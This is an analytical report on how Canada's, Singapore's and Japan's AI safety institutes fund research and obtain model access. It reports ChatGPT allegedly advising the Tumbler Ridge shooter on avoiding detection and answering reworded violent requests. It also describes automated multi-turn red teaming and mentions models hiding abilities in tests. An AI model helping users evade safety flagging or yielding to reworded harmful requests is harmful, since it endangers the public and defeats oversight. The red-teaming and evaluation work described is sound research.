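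To examine the model, the institute would test how ChatGPT responds to users, whereas examining the protocols would mean studying how the company flags conversations and decides which ones to report to the police.

*Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported Solomon's statement on 10 April that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was working on a report. Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* reported that he corrected himself on 30 April. The institute was still settling what OpenAI would provide, and the talks covered sensitive information about algorithms. Neither story mentioned special access to a model. The institute has no regulatory authority, as Lowey noted, so it had little power to insist on more.

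Starting with the protocols made sense because tests of the model could not explain why people had decided not to call the police after OpenAI's software flagged the first account. Marc Miller, the culture minister, called this "fundamentally a human error". Solomon wanted to know how serious a threat had to be before OpenAI acted, which outside researchers also can't learn from the public version of ChatGPT.

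The model's behaviour also mattered. In September, Mark Follman of the American magazine *Mother Jones* was the first to report publicly what was in the shooter's two ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT had reportedly explained why OpenAI flagged the first account and advised the shooter on how to avoid being flagged again. It also answered some violent requests that it had first refused, after the shooter repeated or slightly reworded them (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

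A university team could look for the same weakness in the public product, though it would risk losing its account for sending violent prompts. The team could not find out whether OpenAI's systems had ever flagged the second account. Follman asked the company this and was still waiting for an answer in late September.

The institute does not appear to have published the report that Solomon promised, and its website had nothing on OpenAI in July 2026. Solomon originally asked the institute to advise his own office, so it may have given him its findings privately. In that case, outside researchers can't check what OpenAI showed the institute or what the institute concluded.

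### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 but did not release it to the public because it was so good at hacking. Through a program called Project Glasswing, selected organizations use it to find security flaws in their own systems so they can fix them before attackers have equally capable models. By early June, these organizations had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered highly or critically severe, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026).

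Solomon confirmed on 2 June that the Canadian government had joined. It gets access through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the Communications Security Establishment, the country's electronic intelligence agency. Neither Solomon nor Anthropic announced a role for the Canadian institute.

BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reports Solomon's statement that the access would help the country's cyber defenders understand weaknesses and protect government services and critical infrastructure. A safety researcher would want to study the model itself, for instance to see whether it hides its abilities during a test. Permission to scan software with Mythos does not necessarily allow this, nor does it imply access to the model's parameters.

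University laboratories would probably not have qualified anyway. Anthropic told BetaKit that it was limiting the program to national security and to organizations that manage critical infrastructure, such as power, water and health care. The company did not name the Canadian participants.

Canadian access depends on American policy. Later that month, the US government directed Anthropic to restrict two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of concerns about the models' hacking abilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026). The restriction applied to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably screen them out, so it shut off the models for everyone (Digital Journal, *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*, 2026). The US government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users around the world regained access the next day (Center for AI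 Safety, *AISN #76*). It is unclear whether the order also interrupted the Canadian agency's use of the older Mythos Preview.

OpenAI limited the preview of its GPT-5.6 model to the United States in late June, then released the model to the public on 9 July. Even short interruptions like these can disrupt a study, and an agreement between the Canadian institute and the developer would not override an American order.

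### Agreements since July 2026

The clearest new offer to Canadian academics came from Anthropic, which announced Claude credits for universities in July. The credits are part of the company's own program, and McLauchlan reported no role for the Canadian institute in distributing them.

In September, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others signed an agreement with the federal government about data centres. It sets standards for electricity costs, water use and benefits to local communities, but the government will not enforce them (CP24, *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears*, 2026). The agreement does not cover research access to models.

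Canada's partnership with the United Kingdom on evaluations and information sharing, renewed in October, has more to do with safety research. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) states that the two governments will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The statement contains no commitments to university researchers, who are unlikely to see reports shared through intelligence channels.

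On 9 November, Canada signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and the French developer Mistral also signed. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) opens with a shared interest in AI that is safe, secure, useful and widely available. By early December there was no public evidence that the declaration had led any of these developers to open a model to Canadian academics.

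### Whether CIFAR's researchers received access

There is no public evidence that researchers funded through CIFAR received access through any of these arrangements. For Mythos, this absence is fairly good evidence that they received none, because Anthropic described who could take part and university laboratories did not fit the description. It is much weaker evidence for Cohere, since an unpublished agreement could include terms for researchers. The institute was still negotiating its own access with OpenAI at the end of April, so it may have had little to share by then.

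Individual researchers may have unannounced access. A CIFAR grant holder could be an unnamed partner in a National Research Council project or have a private arrangement with a developer. Other grant holders would have no way to apply for the same terms.

Extending the institute's access to academics would also create a conflict over publication. CIFAR generally expects open results from its program, while OpenAI has reason to keep some of its detection rules secret because people could use them to avoid being caught. The institute could let a few researchers see the material under a confidentiality agreement that settles in advance what they can publish. Cohere looks like the easiest company to try this with, because it already has a research partnership with the institute and, as a Canadian company, is probably less exposed to sudden American restrictions on foreign users.

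## Singapore's Digital Trust Centre and its grants

In May 2024 Singapore's government gave the role of AI safety institute to an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). The Centre had spent its first year and a half on privacy, digital identity and secure computing. It does its own research and gives grants to other universities and research institutes.

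### From digital trust to AI safety

The government announced the Centre in June 2022 to develop "trust technology", tools that let people share data, prove who they are or check a calculation without relying on each other's honesty. Federated learning, for example, lets several hospitals train a model together while each keeps its own patients' records. Biometric Update's *Singapore to foster digital identity trust with new research center* reported that the government had picked NTU to run the Centre and would probably name NTU professor Lam Kwok Yan its first executive director. Lam now holds that post.

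Lam's welcome message, in the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us*, sets out three tasks: training researchers and engineers, funding research at Singapore's universities and institutes, and helping companies adopt trust technology. It doesn't mention AI safety. But one of the four topics in the Centre's first grant call, which opened in June 2023, was how to test AI models for problems such as bias and made-up answers. When Singapore wanted an AI safety institute a year later, the Centre already had researchers, a budget and several AI projects, so using it was probably faster than setting up a new centre.

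The Centre shares the work with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that develops Singapore's digital economy. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, IMDA is the overall agency for the institute, develops basic policy and deals with other governments. The Centre leads the technical work.

### The S$50 million grant

IMDA and the National Research Foundation, which funds research for the government, gave the Centre S$50 million starting 1 October 2022. Lam's message calls this a five-year investment, so the grant should end around 30 September 2027.

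There is no public evidence that the funders have renewed the Digital Trust Centre's 2022 grant. In November 2026, the centre's home page still mentioned only that grant. The government has new money for AI research and has promised new research centres in fields that include responsible AI, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore invests over S$1 billion in national AI research and development plan* (2026). Those centres could take on similar work, but the plan is separate from the grant.

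### The 2023 research call

The Digital Trust Centre's first call, the *Research Grant Call*, offered universities and public research institutes in Singapore up to S$2 million per project over up to three years. Applicants had two months, until 30 August 2023, and had to explain what was new about the research, how industry might use it and why it mattered to Singapore. The Centre planned to announce the winners on 30 November, with projects starting from December.

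The S$2 million includes 30% for indirect costs, such as administration and buildings. If that is 30% of the whole grant, the team has S$1.4 million left for research. If it is 30% of the direct costs, the team has about S$1.54 million (S$2 million ÷ 1.3).

The second method is more likely, because other public funders in Singapore use it. The Institute for Adult Learning's *Harmonized Grant Agreement* allows indirect costs of up to 30% of eligible direct costs. AI Singapore's *Annex B Instructions to Institutions Appointed Auditor on Financial Audit* (2022) also directs auditors to check indirect costs against direct costs.

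S$1.54 million over three years is about S$513,000 a year. If a postdoctoral researcher costs S$100,000 a year, a team could employ four and have about S$113,000 left for compute, equipment and travel. One of CIFAR's first Catalyst grants, at C$100,000 for one year, would pay for about one such researcher and leave little or nothing for compute.

The Digital Trust Centre funded nine projects, according to its *Grant Calls*. Three went to NTU, three to the state-run Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A\*STAR), two to the National University of Singapore (NUS) and one to Singapore Management University (SMU).

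### The 2024 innovation call

The second call opened on 17 June 2024, about a month after the government designated the Centre as its AI safety institute. It was aimed more at products than at basic research. Every university or institute had to work with a company with a presence in Singapore, and the team had to start from a real problem in which trust was a major concern.

The Digital Trust Centre's *Innovation Grant Call* offered up to S$1 million for 12 months, again including 30% for indirect costs. By the same calculation, this left about S$769,000 for the research. Only the university or institute could receive the money. The company, which IMDA called a "project sponsor", had to contribute staff time and could add equipment, data or cash.

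If a company contributed cash, the amount determined who owned the resulting intellectual property. That may suit a team building a commercial tool, but it could be awkward for a team testing the company's product, because the company might end up owning the test.

The Centre also offered help that CIFAR's Catalyst grants do not include. Subject to availability, teams could ask for time from its software engineers or use its "sandbox", a secure computing environment for trying out trust technology. The sandbox could ease a shortage of compute, but the Centre did not say that the sandbox contained AI models that researchers could not get elsewhere.

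"Safe AI" was one of the subjects in the call, alongside encryption, blockchains and digital identity, and covered harmful content, disinformation and making models follow human values. Most of the eight winning projects are about something else, such as predicting ships' fuel use or monitoring incidents in preschools. Two deal more directly with AI safety. One at SMU aims to safeguard large models by studying cause and effect, and one at NUS is developing a blockchain-based system that lets several parties evaluate an AI model.

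The papers a grant supports don't always match its title. The NUS grant supported Hanzhang Qin's work on *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), which is about solving mathematical planning problems under uncertainty. The project may well have produced other papers closer to its stated subject.

The Centre has not announced a grant call specifically on AI safety since then. Its PhD scholarships, offered as the *Research Scholarship at DTC*, are not a substitute because they are for students who work on AI in the built environment, in fields that include civil engineering and energy.

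### How much goes to AI safety

The Centre does not publish a budget for AI safety, but its projects allow a rough estimate. The Digital Trust Centre's *About us*, a page on the safety institute's work, counts six funded projects as relevant:

| Project | Host | Relevance, according to the Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable computation in the face of malicious adversaries | NTU | Improving language models |
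| A framework for continual fairness testing and repair | A\*STAR | Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) |
| Trust verification in reinforcement learning | A\*STAR | Disinformation and made-up answers |
| More trustworthy generative AI through robustness and fewer hallucinations | NTU | Preventing harmful output |
| Evaluating and reducing the risks of diffusion models | NTU | Red-teaming |
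| Scalable evaluation for trustworthy explainable AI | NUS | Improving language models |

All six come from the 2023 call, so the institute inherited them. Researchers proposed them months before Singapore had an AI safety institute.

Some of the projects fit the AI safety label better than others. The NTU project looks for ways to stop diffusion models, the systems behind many image generators, from producing unfair or toxic pictures. Kong Wai Kin Adams, a computer scientist, leads it with Xu Hong from the university's School of Social Sciences, according to NTU. Verifiable computation, which lets someone prove that a computer did a calculation correctly, is further from AI safety as most people would understand it. But similar methods could support the proofs about AI models that Nicolas Papernot, the CIFAR co-director, hopes for.

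The six projects received at most S$12 million in total, or 24% of the Centre's S$50 million. Adding the two safety projects from the innovation call raises the maximum to S$14 million, or 28%. A stricter count, limited to the two projects that the Centre files under "Safe AI" or "AI Safety", lowers it to S$4 million, or 8%.

None of these figures includes the institute's own tests and research. The 17 grants from both calls cost at most S$26 million, so the Centre had at least S$24 million for everything else, including its engineers, scholarships and sandbox. It is unclear how much of that supports AI safety, or how much IMDA spends on testing from its own budget.

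Little time remains for another large funding round. The innovation projects were due to finish from early 2026, and three-year projects from the first call are finishing about now if they started on time. Unless the funders extend the S$50 million grant, it will end before a new three-year project could finish.

### AI Singapore's grants

AI Singapore, the national AI program, also funds AI safety research, but its money does not come from the safety institute. The two are easy to confuse because they fund many of the same universities. They are also connected through NTU, whose provost was appointed to run AI Singapore, according to CNA's *NTU provost Christian Wolfrum appointed to lead Singapore's national AI programme* (2026).

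Of AI Singapore's grant calls, the *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (2025) is the closest to the institute's subject. It offered up to S$1.2 million per proposal over up to three years. Each team had to combine technical experts, who could receive up to S$900,000, with experts in the social sciences, humanities or arts, who could receive up to S$300,000. The four themes were discrimination, copyright, social resilience, and the control of AI agents, including their alignment, safety and evaluation. Projects were due to start on 1 January 2026.

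| Call | Run by | Maximum grant | Left after 30% on direct costs | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research call, 2023 | Digital Trust Centre | S$2 million | About S$1.54 million | Up to three years |
| Innovation call, 2024 | Digital Trust Centre | S$1 million | About S$769,000 | 12 months |
| Joint research and governance call, 2025 | AI Singapore | S$1.2 million | About S$923,000 | Up to three years |

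An earlier AI Singapore program offered larger grants. In July 2023, AI Singapore (2023) announced up to S$20 million for five teams in two "Grand Challenges", which it had designed with the defence ministry and DSO National Laboratories, a defence research organization. Three of the teams are trying to protect the vision systems of self-driving vehicles from attacks that make them misread a scene. Each team could receive up to S$4 million, so these three could receive S$12 million in total, as much as the Centre could have spent on all six projects in its AI safety list.

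The defence ministry also wants technology it can use itself, and the projects study vehicles rather than chatbots or general-purpose agents. Still, a Singaporean academic who wants to study how AI systems fail may be more likely to find an open call at AI Singapore than at the safety institute. AI Singapore also runs *International Grant Calls*, including one with a South Korean government funder.

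### The institute's own research and partners

The Centre's research agenda includes ways to stop models from generating harmful content, to tell AI-generated text from human writing, and to trace harmful images or recordings to the people who made them. It also includes using language models to attack other language models, which could find weaknesses faster than people can. One item, training models on specialist knowledge, seems more about making them useful than making them safe.

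More recently, the institute has concentrated on testing AI agents and checking whether models are safe in languages other than English. It works on these tests with the Canadian, Japanese and South Korean institutes, among others. In 2026 it also ran a challenge in which people from 14 countries tried to make AI applications leak data in English and regional languages, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's web page *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The institute also works on the problem of people becoming emotionally dependent on AI or letting it do too much of their thinking.

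The institute does not publish how many people work on AI safety. The Centre's goal of training 100 people in research and development covers all of digital trust, so it is a poor guide to the size of the safety team.

The Centre's closest academic partners are the organizations it funds, which are NUS, SMU, A\*STAR and other parts of NTU. Its partners also include two company laboratories at NTU. Mastercard's laboratory works on cybersecurity, and Ant International's works on privacy technology, including language models that protect private data. Ant International is a payments company. A 2024 agreement with the United Kingdom covers joint research and safety testing between the two countries' institutes, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore and UK sign agreement to strengthen global AI safety and governance*. GovInsider's *Singapore, EU set up framework for collaboration to enhance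 AI safety* describes a similar arrangement with the European Union.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has probably had more influence on the international research agenda through a conference than through its grants. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They included academics, government officials and staff of competing AI developers, from both China and the United States.

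*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sorts the resulting list of research problems into three areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers building systems that behave as intended, and control covers monitoring systems in use and stepping in when something goes wrong. An eight-person committee wrote the first draft from existing research agendas, then revised it after several rounds of comments from participants.

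The participants agreed on what to study but did not settle how dangerous AI is. Song and colleagues record wide disagreement about whether people are likely to lose control of it in the next several years. The agreement also left out policy research. This narrower scope made agreement easier, particularly between people whose governments and employers compete.

The Centre played a fairly small part. Lam contributed as the institute's representative, and Luke Ong, another NTU professor, sat on the drafting committee. IMDA provided two of the five writing coordinators. For the second edition, IMDA staff served on the secretariat with people from Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, two organizations that work on AI risk.

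*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) followed a meeting in May 2026. It added a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The same researchers also wrote a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

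Neither edition comes with funding. Bengio and colleagues hope to inform research funding, but the Centre has not announced a grant call based on the priorities. AI Singapore's call on agents overlaps with them, but AI Singapore announced it 11 days before the 2025 conference.

One of the priorities, the "double-blind" evaluations that Song and colleagues want, would suit the Centre particularly well. In these evaluations, the tester cannot see the model's parameters and the developer cannot see the tests. This protects the company's secrets and makes it harder for the company to prepare for particular questions. Since 2023 the Centre has funded encryption and secure hardware designed for this sort of problem, where two parties need a result but neither wants to reveal its data. If the Centre built such a system, academics might be able to test models that companies won't hand over, though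 it would not help researchers who need to look inside a model.

### Access to AI models

There is no public evidence that any developer gives outside researchers access to its models through the Singaporean institute. The Centre doesn't list the models its grant holders use. Much of their research, such as the NTU project on image generators, could use open-weight models.

Singapore has signed several agreements with AI companies in 2026, mostly about using AI. OpenAI committed more than S$300 million to a partnership on applied AI, training and wider adoption, according to MDDI's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*. Google's agreement offers more to researchers. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, will train local scientists to use its AI research tools and will work with IMDA on safety benchmarks for different languages and media, according to Google and MDDI's *Singapore and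 Google partner to accelerate AI for good*. The training is for using AI in research, not for studying AI safety.

Microsoft's agreement with IMDA comes closest to providing model access. Lee (2026) reported in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* that the two would look for ways to access the most advanced models for testing. The safety institute will help develop a framework for trusted access, according to TechNode Global. Microsoft and IMDA may also share what they learn with "relevant ecosystem partners", which could include universities. As of June, this was still a plan to explore access. Microsoft would presumably need consent from OpenAI or Anthropic to offer more than ordinary use of their models.

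Anthropic signed an agreement with the ministry in October and promised technical exchanges on evaluating its models. Anthropic's head of Asia-Pacific policy told reporters that Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models (Koh 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*), though Anthropic has described early access as part of its work with the American, British and Japanese institutes. Its agreement with Australia includes research with Australian universities, but there is no sign of a similar promise in Singapore.

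Academics can still approach developers directly. OpenAI is funding a team at NTU's business school that is building a tool to predict how people will respond to policies such as cash handouts. The team was one of 14 winners of a worldwide call, according to *NTU team's AI tool among 14 projects worldwide funded by OpenAI* (Koh, 2026), and the institute had no reported role.

### What a university host can and cannot do

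A university is a good place for the slower parts of safety research. The Centre can train PhD students, publish its methods and work on a problem for years without needing to deliver a product. It can draw on specialists, such as cryptographers and social scientists, whom a small government office could not afford to employ full-time. Its grants also support expertise elsewhere in Singapore.

The Centre is part of NTU, so it may have a conflict of interest when choosing between NTU and other institutions. NTU received five of the 17 grants, A\*STAR six, NUS four and SMU two. This does not look like favouritism, though the number of applications from each is unknown. The Centre's summaries of the two calls do not name the people who judged the applications.

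The larger limitation of basing the institute at a university is in dealing with AI companies. A university cannot make rules for developers, and a developer may worry about showing an unreleased model to a centre with many students and visiting researchers. The 2026 agreements were between companies and either IMDA or the ministry, so academics still depend on officials to negotiate for them.

Being at a university does not make the institute independent of government either. IMDA helps pay for the Centre, oversees the institute and promotes the digital industry, whereas CIFAR chooses its projects with some independence from the department that funds it. The state also has a financial interest in at least one AI developer through GIC, its sovereign wealth fund, which led a US$30 billion investment round in Anthropic in February 2026. NTU researchers with the right to publish could make it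 harder to suppress an unwelcome finding about Anthropic's model, Claude, but only if they had enough access to the model to reach such a finding.

The most immediate problem is that the Centre depends on a grant with less than a year left. Good researchers usually look for their next job well before their contracts end, so the institute could start losing experienced staff before September 2027 unless the funders announce a renewal soon.

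## Japan's partnership with four national research institutes

J-AISI is a small office inside a government agency, and it relies on four national research institutes for much of its research. Each institute registers some of its own AI safety work under a partnership with J-AISI. University researchers mostly take part through the institutes, as subcontractors or collaborators.

- The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) does applied research for industry and writes guidelines on the quality of AI systems.
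- The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) works on networks and language technology, and holds a huge collection of Japanese web text.
- The National Institute of Informatics (NII) is an academic institute for computer science. Its projects include an effort to build fully open Japanese language models.
- RIKEN is a large institute for the natural sciences. Its registered projects include work on fairness, privacy and the mathematics of machine learning.

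### Who runs J-AISI

The Cabinet Office leads a council of 12 ministries and agencies that sets the government's AI safety policy. Below the council, J-AISI's executive director chairs a steering committee that reviews the projects. The secretariat does the daily work from within the IPA, which answers to the industry ministry and the Digital Agency, according to Japan AISI's *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2026).

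As of July 2026, Japan AISI's executive director was Akiko Murakami, a former IBM researcher who is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo Holdings. Satoshi Sekine, one of three deputies, also works at NII's research centre for large language models, according to his talk on a Japanese safety benchmark, *生成AIの安全性ベンチマークをAll Japan/One Teamで構築するプロジェクト* (Sekine, 2025). Murakami sat on NII's steering committee, according to a list of positions from Japan AISI (2025). These ties may help explain why NII has more projects in the partnership than any other member.

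In March 2026 J-AISI had about 30 staff, including part-timers. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) puts the UK institute's staff at about 200 and the US centre's at about 60.

### What the partnership agreement provides

J-AISI's partnership agreement (*日本ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュートパートナーシップ協定*) took effect on 6 August 2024. Under it, J-AISI and its partners can do joint research, and the partners advise J-AISI and keep it informed about their own work. J-AISI and the partners publicize the results together. J-AISI and a partner agree on which projects to include, the steering committee discusses them, and J-AISI then registers them.

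Under the agreement, partners pay no membership fee, and J-AISI does not promise them research funding or access to AI models. Partners keep the intellectual property from their own work, while all members share the copyright in anything the secretariat produces for the partnership.

The confidentiality terms could matter more in future. Members must not disclose secrets they learn through the partnership, and they can sign separate agreements to exchange more sensitive material. If J-AISI obtained confidential details of a commercial model, it could already share them with NII or AIST under these terms, provided the developer consented.

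The agreement does not limit membership to national institutes. To join, an organization must do relevant work, accept the terms and get a recommendation from a government ministry or agency. J-AISI accepts applications at any time, and an organization can register a single department or project. A university laboratory could therefore join in principle, but as of July 2026 the only members were the four institutes and the IPA, a narrower membership than that of South Korea's consortium.

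### Who pays for the work

J-AISI gets some of its money from BRIDGE, a Cabinet Office program that helps bring research into use. The Cabinet Office transfers the money to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which passes it to the IPA, according to METI's *AI安全性確保に関する調査・分析・普及展開事業* (2025). J-AISI planned to use open calls to hire contractors for surveys, international strategy and work on evaluation methods. The plan included no grants for university researchers.

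The government does not appear to have published a total budget for J-AISI, so the institute's spending is hard to compare with Canada's or Singapore's.

J-AISI also advises six other BRIDGE projects, on subjects such as medical language models, help for disaster victims and accidents in public infrastructure. It keeps the project teams informed about AI safety abroad and uses their findings in its guides. This gives it some influence over the research, but other bodies provide and control the funding.

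One of the six is a large AI safety project funded by the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a government agency that pays for industrial research. The project is the clearest example of public money reaching universities through one of J-AISI's partners.

### The 20 partnership projects

Japan AISI's *Introduction to AI safety initiatives on the J-AISI Partnership*, published in September 2025, lists 20 projects. NII had six, NICT and RIKEN four each, and AIST and the IPA three each.

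The partners registered 19 of the 20 projects in August or September 2024, within two months of the agreement taking effect. RIKEN's entries include papers from 2022 and 2023, so some of the work was already finished. The partnership therefore seems to have begun mostly by putting existing research under a common label. J-AISI is listed as a participant in only one project, on automated red teaming.

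The list includes no funders and very few universities. The only two universities it describes as partners are foreign: National Taiwan University and Télécom SudParis, a French engineering school. Both do joint research with NICT and send it interns. NII mentions "many other researchers", so Japanese academics may well work on other projects.

The table shows the main projects, including two that are better documented elsewhere: AIST's work for NEDO and J-AISI's research with Kyoto University.

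| Institute | Project | Funder named | Universities named | Models studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NII | AnswerCarefully, a safety dataset | None | None | Open and closed models that can answer in Japanese |
| NII and J-AISI | Automated red teaming over several turns | None | None | None named |
| NII | Fully open Japanese language models | None | None | The project's own LLM-jp models |
| NICT | Fact-checking of model output | None | None | NICT's own language model |
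| RIKEN | Helping people make fairer decisions | None | None | A teaching system built by the researchers |
| AIST | AI safety enhancement | NEDO | Tokyo, the Ryukyus, Nagoya and Tokyo University of Science | Mainly models that handle both images and text |
| J-AISI | Law and standards for AI | None | Kyoto | None |

### NII's datasets and red teaming

AnswerCarefully is a set of 1,800 risky questions in Japanese, each with a suitable answer, all written by hand. Developers can use 1,464 of the pairs to train a model to answer safely and the other 336 to test it. The questions cover 56 kinds of harm, including some that a test translated from English would probably miss, such as the "ore-ore" scam, in which a caller pretends to be a relative of the victim. The answers are meant to be helpful as well as harmless, so a model should not refuse everything.

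NII used 183 questions from an earlier version to test models in two ways. The first test examined how closely automatic scoring matches human judgment. Three experienced people judged each answer from 12 open and closed systems, and NII had disputed answers judged again. The second test used automatic scoring on open models. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Microsoft's Phi-3 did well, although Qwen gave some answers in English. LLM-jp was among the better Japanese models.

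Small differences between models in these rankings mean little, because the margin of error is about six percentage points for a model that answers 80% of the 183 questions acceptably. NII labels its LLM-jp result "AnswerCarefully x 16", which suggests that the developers had trained the model repeatedly on questions from the same dataset. That would give it an advantage over the other Japanese models. NII also warned that automatic scoring was imperfect.

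Both tests used single questions, but people often get around a model's safeguards over several messages, none of which looks dangerous alone. NII and J-AISI are working on automating such attacks. One language model acts as the attacker. It reads the target's reply, reasons about what to try next and writes another message. The team wants to teach the attacker methods that human testers use.

GOAT, an earlier system of this kind, needed only to send prompts and read the answers. Its developers tested it on GPT-4, a closed model, and Llama 3, an open-weight one. If the Japanese tool works the same way, academics could use it on commercial models without special technical access, though they might still break the companies' terms of service. By September 2025, the team had surveyed earlier methods but had not reported results from its own tool.

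NII's plans for the rest of that fiscal year included a "guardrail", software that screens prompts and answers for harmful content. It also planned to publish an analysis of its collection of prompts designed to defeat safeguards. A separate NII dataset, JSocialFact, contains false and misleading posts from Japanese social media for testing a model's accuracy.

### NICT and RIKEN

NICT provides companies and universities with training text that they would struggle to build themselves. The text comes from about 880 terabytes of mainly Japanese web data that NICT has collected since 2008. The largest dataset is 22.9 terabytes. NICT had not yet removed discriminatory language from it, so developers who want a safe model need to clean it further. Safety researchers could use the same text to study how such language affects a model. NICT's stated aim is to help Japan develop better language models,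 which is industrial policy as much as safety research.

NICT is also building a tool to catch false statements. In a demonstration, its language model wrote the plot of an imaginary film about Motoori Norinaga, a scholar of the Edo period. Software then turned parts of the plot into questions and used WISDOM X, NICT's question-answering system, to look for evidence on the web. The partnership list gives no figures for the tool's accuracy.

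One RIKEN project tries to correct people's biases instead of a model's. The researchers built a system that teaches users to make fairer decisions, and presented the results in 2024 at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. Several participants doubted that the system was fair, but it still led participants to reconsider their views and change the criteria they used.

Another RIKEN study examined what personal information voice assistant apps collect. The apps run on companies' servers, so the researchers could only talk to the apps and analyse their communications, a limitation that safety researchers will recognize. The team concluded that it was less clear how these apps handle personal data than how smartphones do.

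### AIST's project for NEDO

NEDO opened a competition for AI safety research in February 2025, with applications due by 17 March. It offered to cover all the costs, with a budget of about 1.4 billion yen for one year, according to its *「AIセーフティ強化に関する研究開発」公募説明資料* (2025). At about 105 yen to the Canadian dollar, the budget is roughly half of CIFAR's C$27 million, which has to last more than four years.

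The funding was for three connected tasks: developing ways to measure the safety of data, models and whole AI systems; testing at least five AI products used in daily life; and writing guidelines and contributing to international standards. Each applicant had to propose a plan for all three. A large institute could assemble a team for this, but a professor with an idea for a single experiment could not realistically have applied.

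Outside experts reviewed the proposals, and a NEDO committee made the final decision. Applicants gained credit for having a way to work with J-AISI, but NEDO said at its briefing that it did not yet know exactly what the cooperation would involve. It expected the winner to report progress and consider J-AISI's comments.

AIST won the contract, which ran from 23 April 2025 to 31 March 2026. Yutaka Oiwa led the project. AIST's *Research and Development on AI Safety Enhancement* lists the University of Tokyo, the University of the Ryukyus, Nagoya University and Tokyo University of Science as subcontractors on the first two jobs. METI's *AIセーフティ強化に関する研究開発構想* (2025) had set out this arrangement, in which NEDO would fund a lead organization that would pass money on to universities and companies. The universities' shares do not appear to be public.

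Eleven months is short for academic research; projects in the Singaporean centre's first call could last up to three years. A university would find it hard to recruit a PhD student on an eleven-month contract. It is unclear whether the universities received more money after March 2026.

The University of the Ryukyus worked with AIST on what should happen when a doctor and an AI system disagree about a medical image. The researchers discussed with doctors what further information the system should show and how the doctor and the system should reach a decision. They also found that people may misjudge an AI system's accuracy, which affects how they use it. PR Times' *An AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans and AI* (2026) does not name the models or give the number of doctors, so it is hard to judge how widely the finding applies.

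AIST built a test environment for AI that monitors people at home or in care facilities. Real falls are hard to record, so AIST combined recordings of people in a model home with simulated data. A consortium launched in April 2026 is due to use the resulting dataset.

The project's central result is AIST's *マルチモーダル AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2026), a set of guidelines for generative AI that works with both text and images. Experts from companies and universities helped write it. Under the guidelines, developers should decide how well their system must match text to images. A system that inspects bridges, for instance, has to connect the words "crack on the left" with the correct part of the photograph. The guidelines divide this ability into four levels and recommend precautions for each.

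Most of this work is about making ordinary AI products safe, not about whether the most advanced models could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Exceptions include a database of harmful molecules and a prototype that predicts whether the output of a scientific AI model would be dangerous, both listed in a May 2026 presentation, *AIセーフティに関する取り組み* (Oiwa, 2026). Oiwa also presented 15 research topics on the risks of the next five to ten years, including how to prepare for a successor to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. AIST planned to discuss the topics with researchers in Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

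### Kyoto University and J-AISI's own tools

J-AISI and Kyoto University did joint legal research on the European Union's AI Act and the technical standards that go with it. They examined how conformity assessment, in which someone checks a product against agreed requirements, can provide evidence that a law is working. This kind of research needs no special access to models. J-AISI's status report describes the subject in a few lines but doesn't list a budget, researchers or publications.

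J-AISI's most useful product for academics may be the open-source evaluation tool it released in September 2025. J-AISI had already published guides to what an AI safety test should cover, but companies needed specialist knowledge to turn that advice into tests. The tool gives them software and sets of questions to run on their own systems. University researchers can also use the tool and change its code, but they have to arrange their own access to the models they test.

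About ten companies joined a task force in October 2025 to suggest improvements, and it reported in April 2026 in J-AISI's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report* (2026). Academics could more easily join another project, "All Japan/One Team", which Sekine presented in October 2025 with an invitation to take part. Subcommittees are designing Japanese safety benchmarks and preparing sample questions, though J-AISI has not announced pay or grants for contributors.

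Japan takes part in the International Network's joint exercises and also makes its own tests, as the tool and NII's datasets show. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues had expected it to reuse tests from other countries.

### What open Japanese models allow

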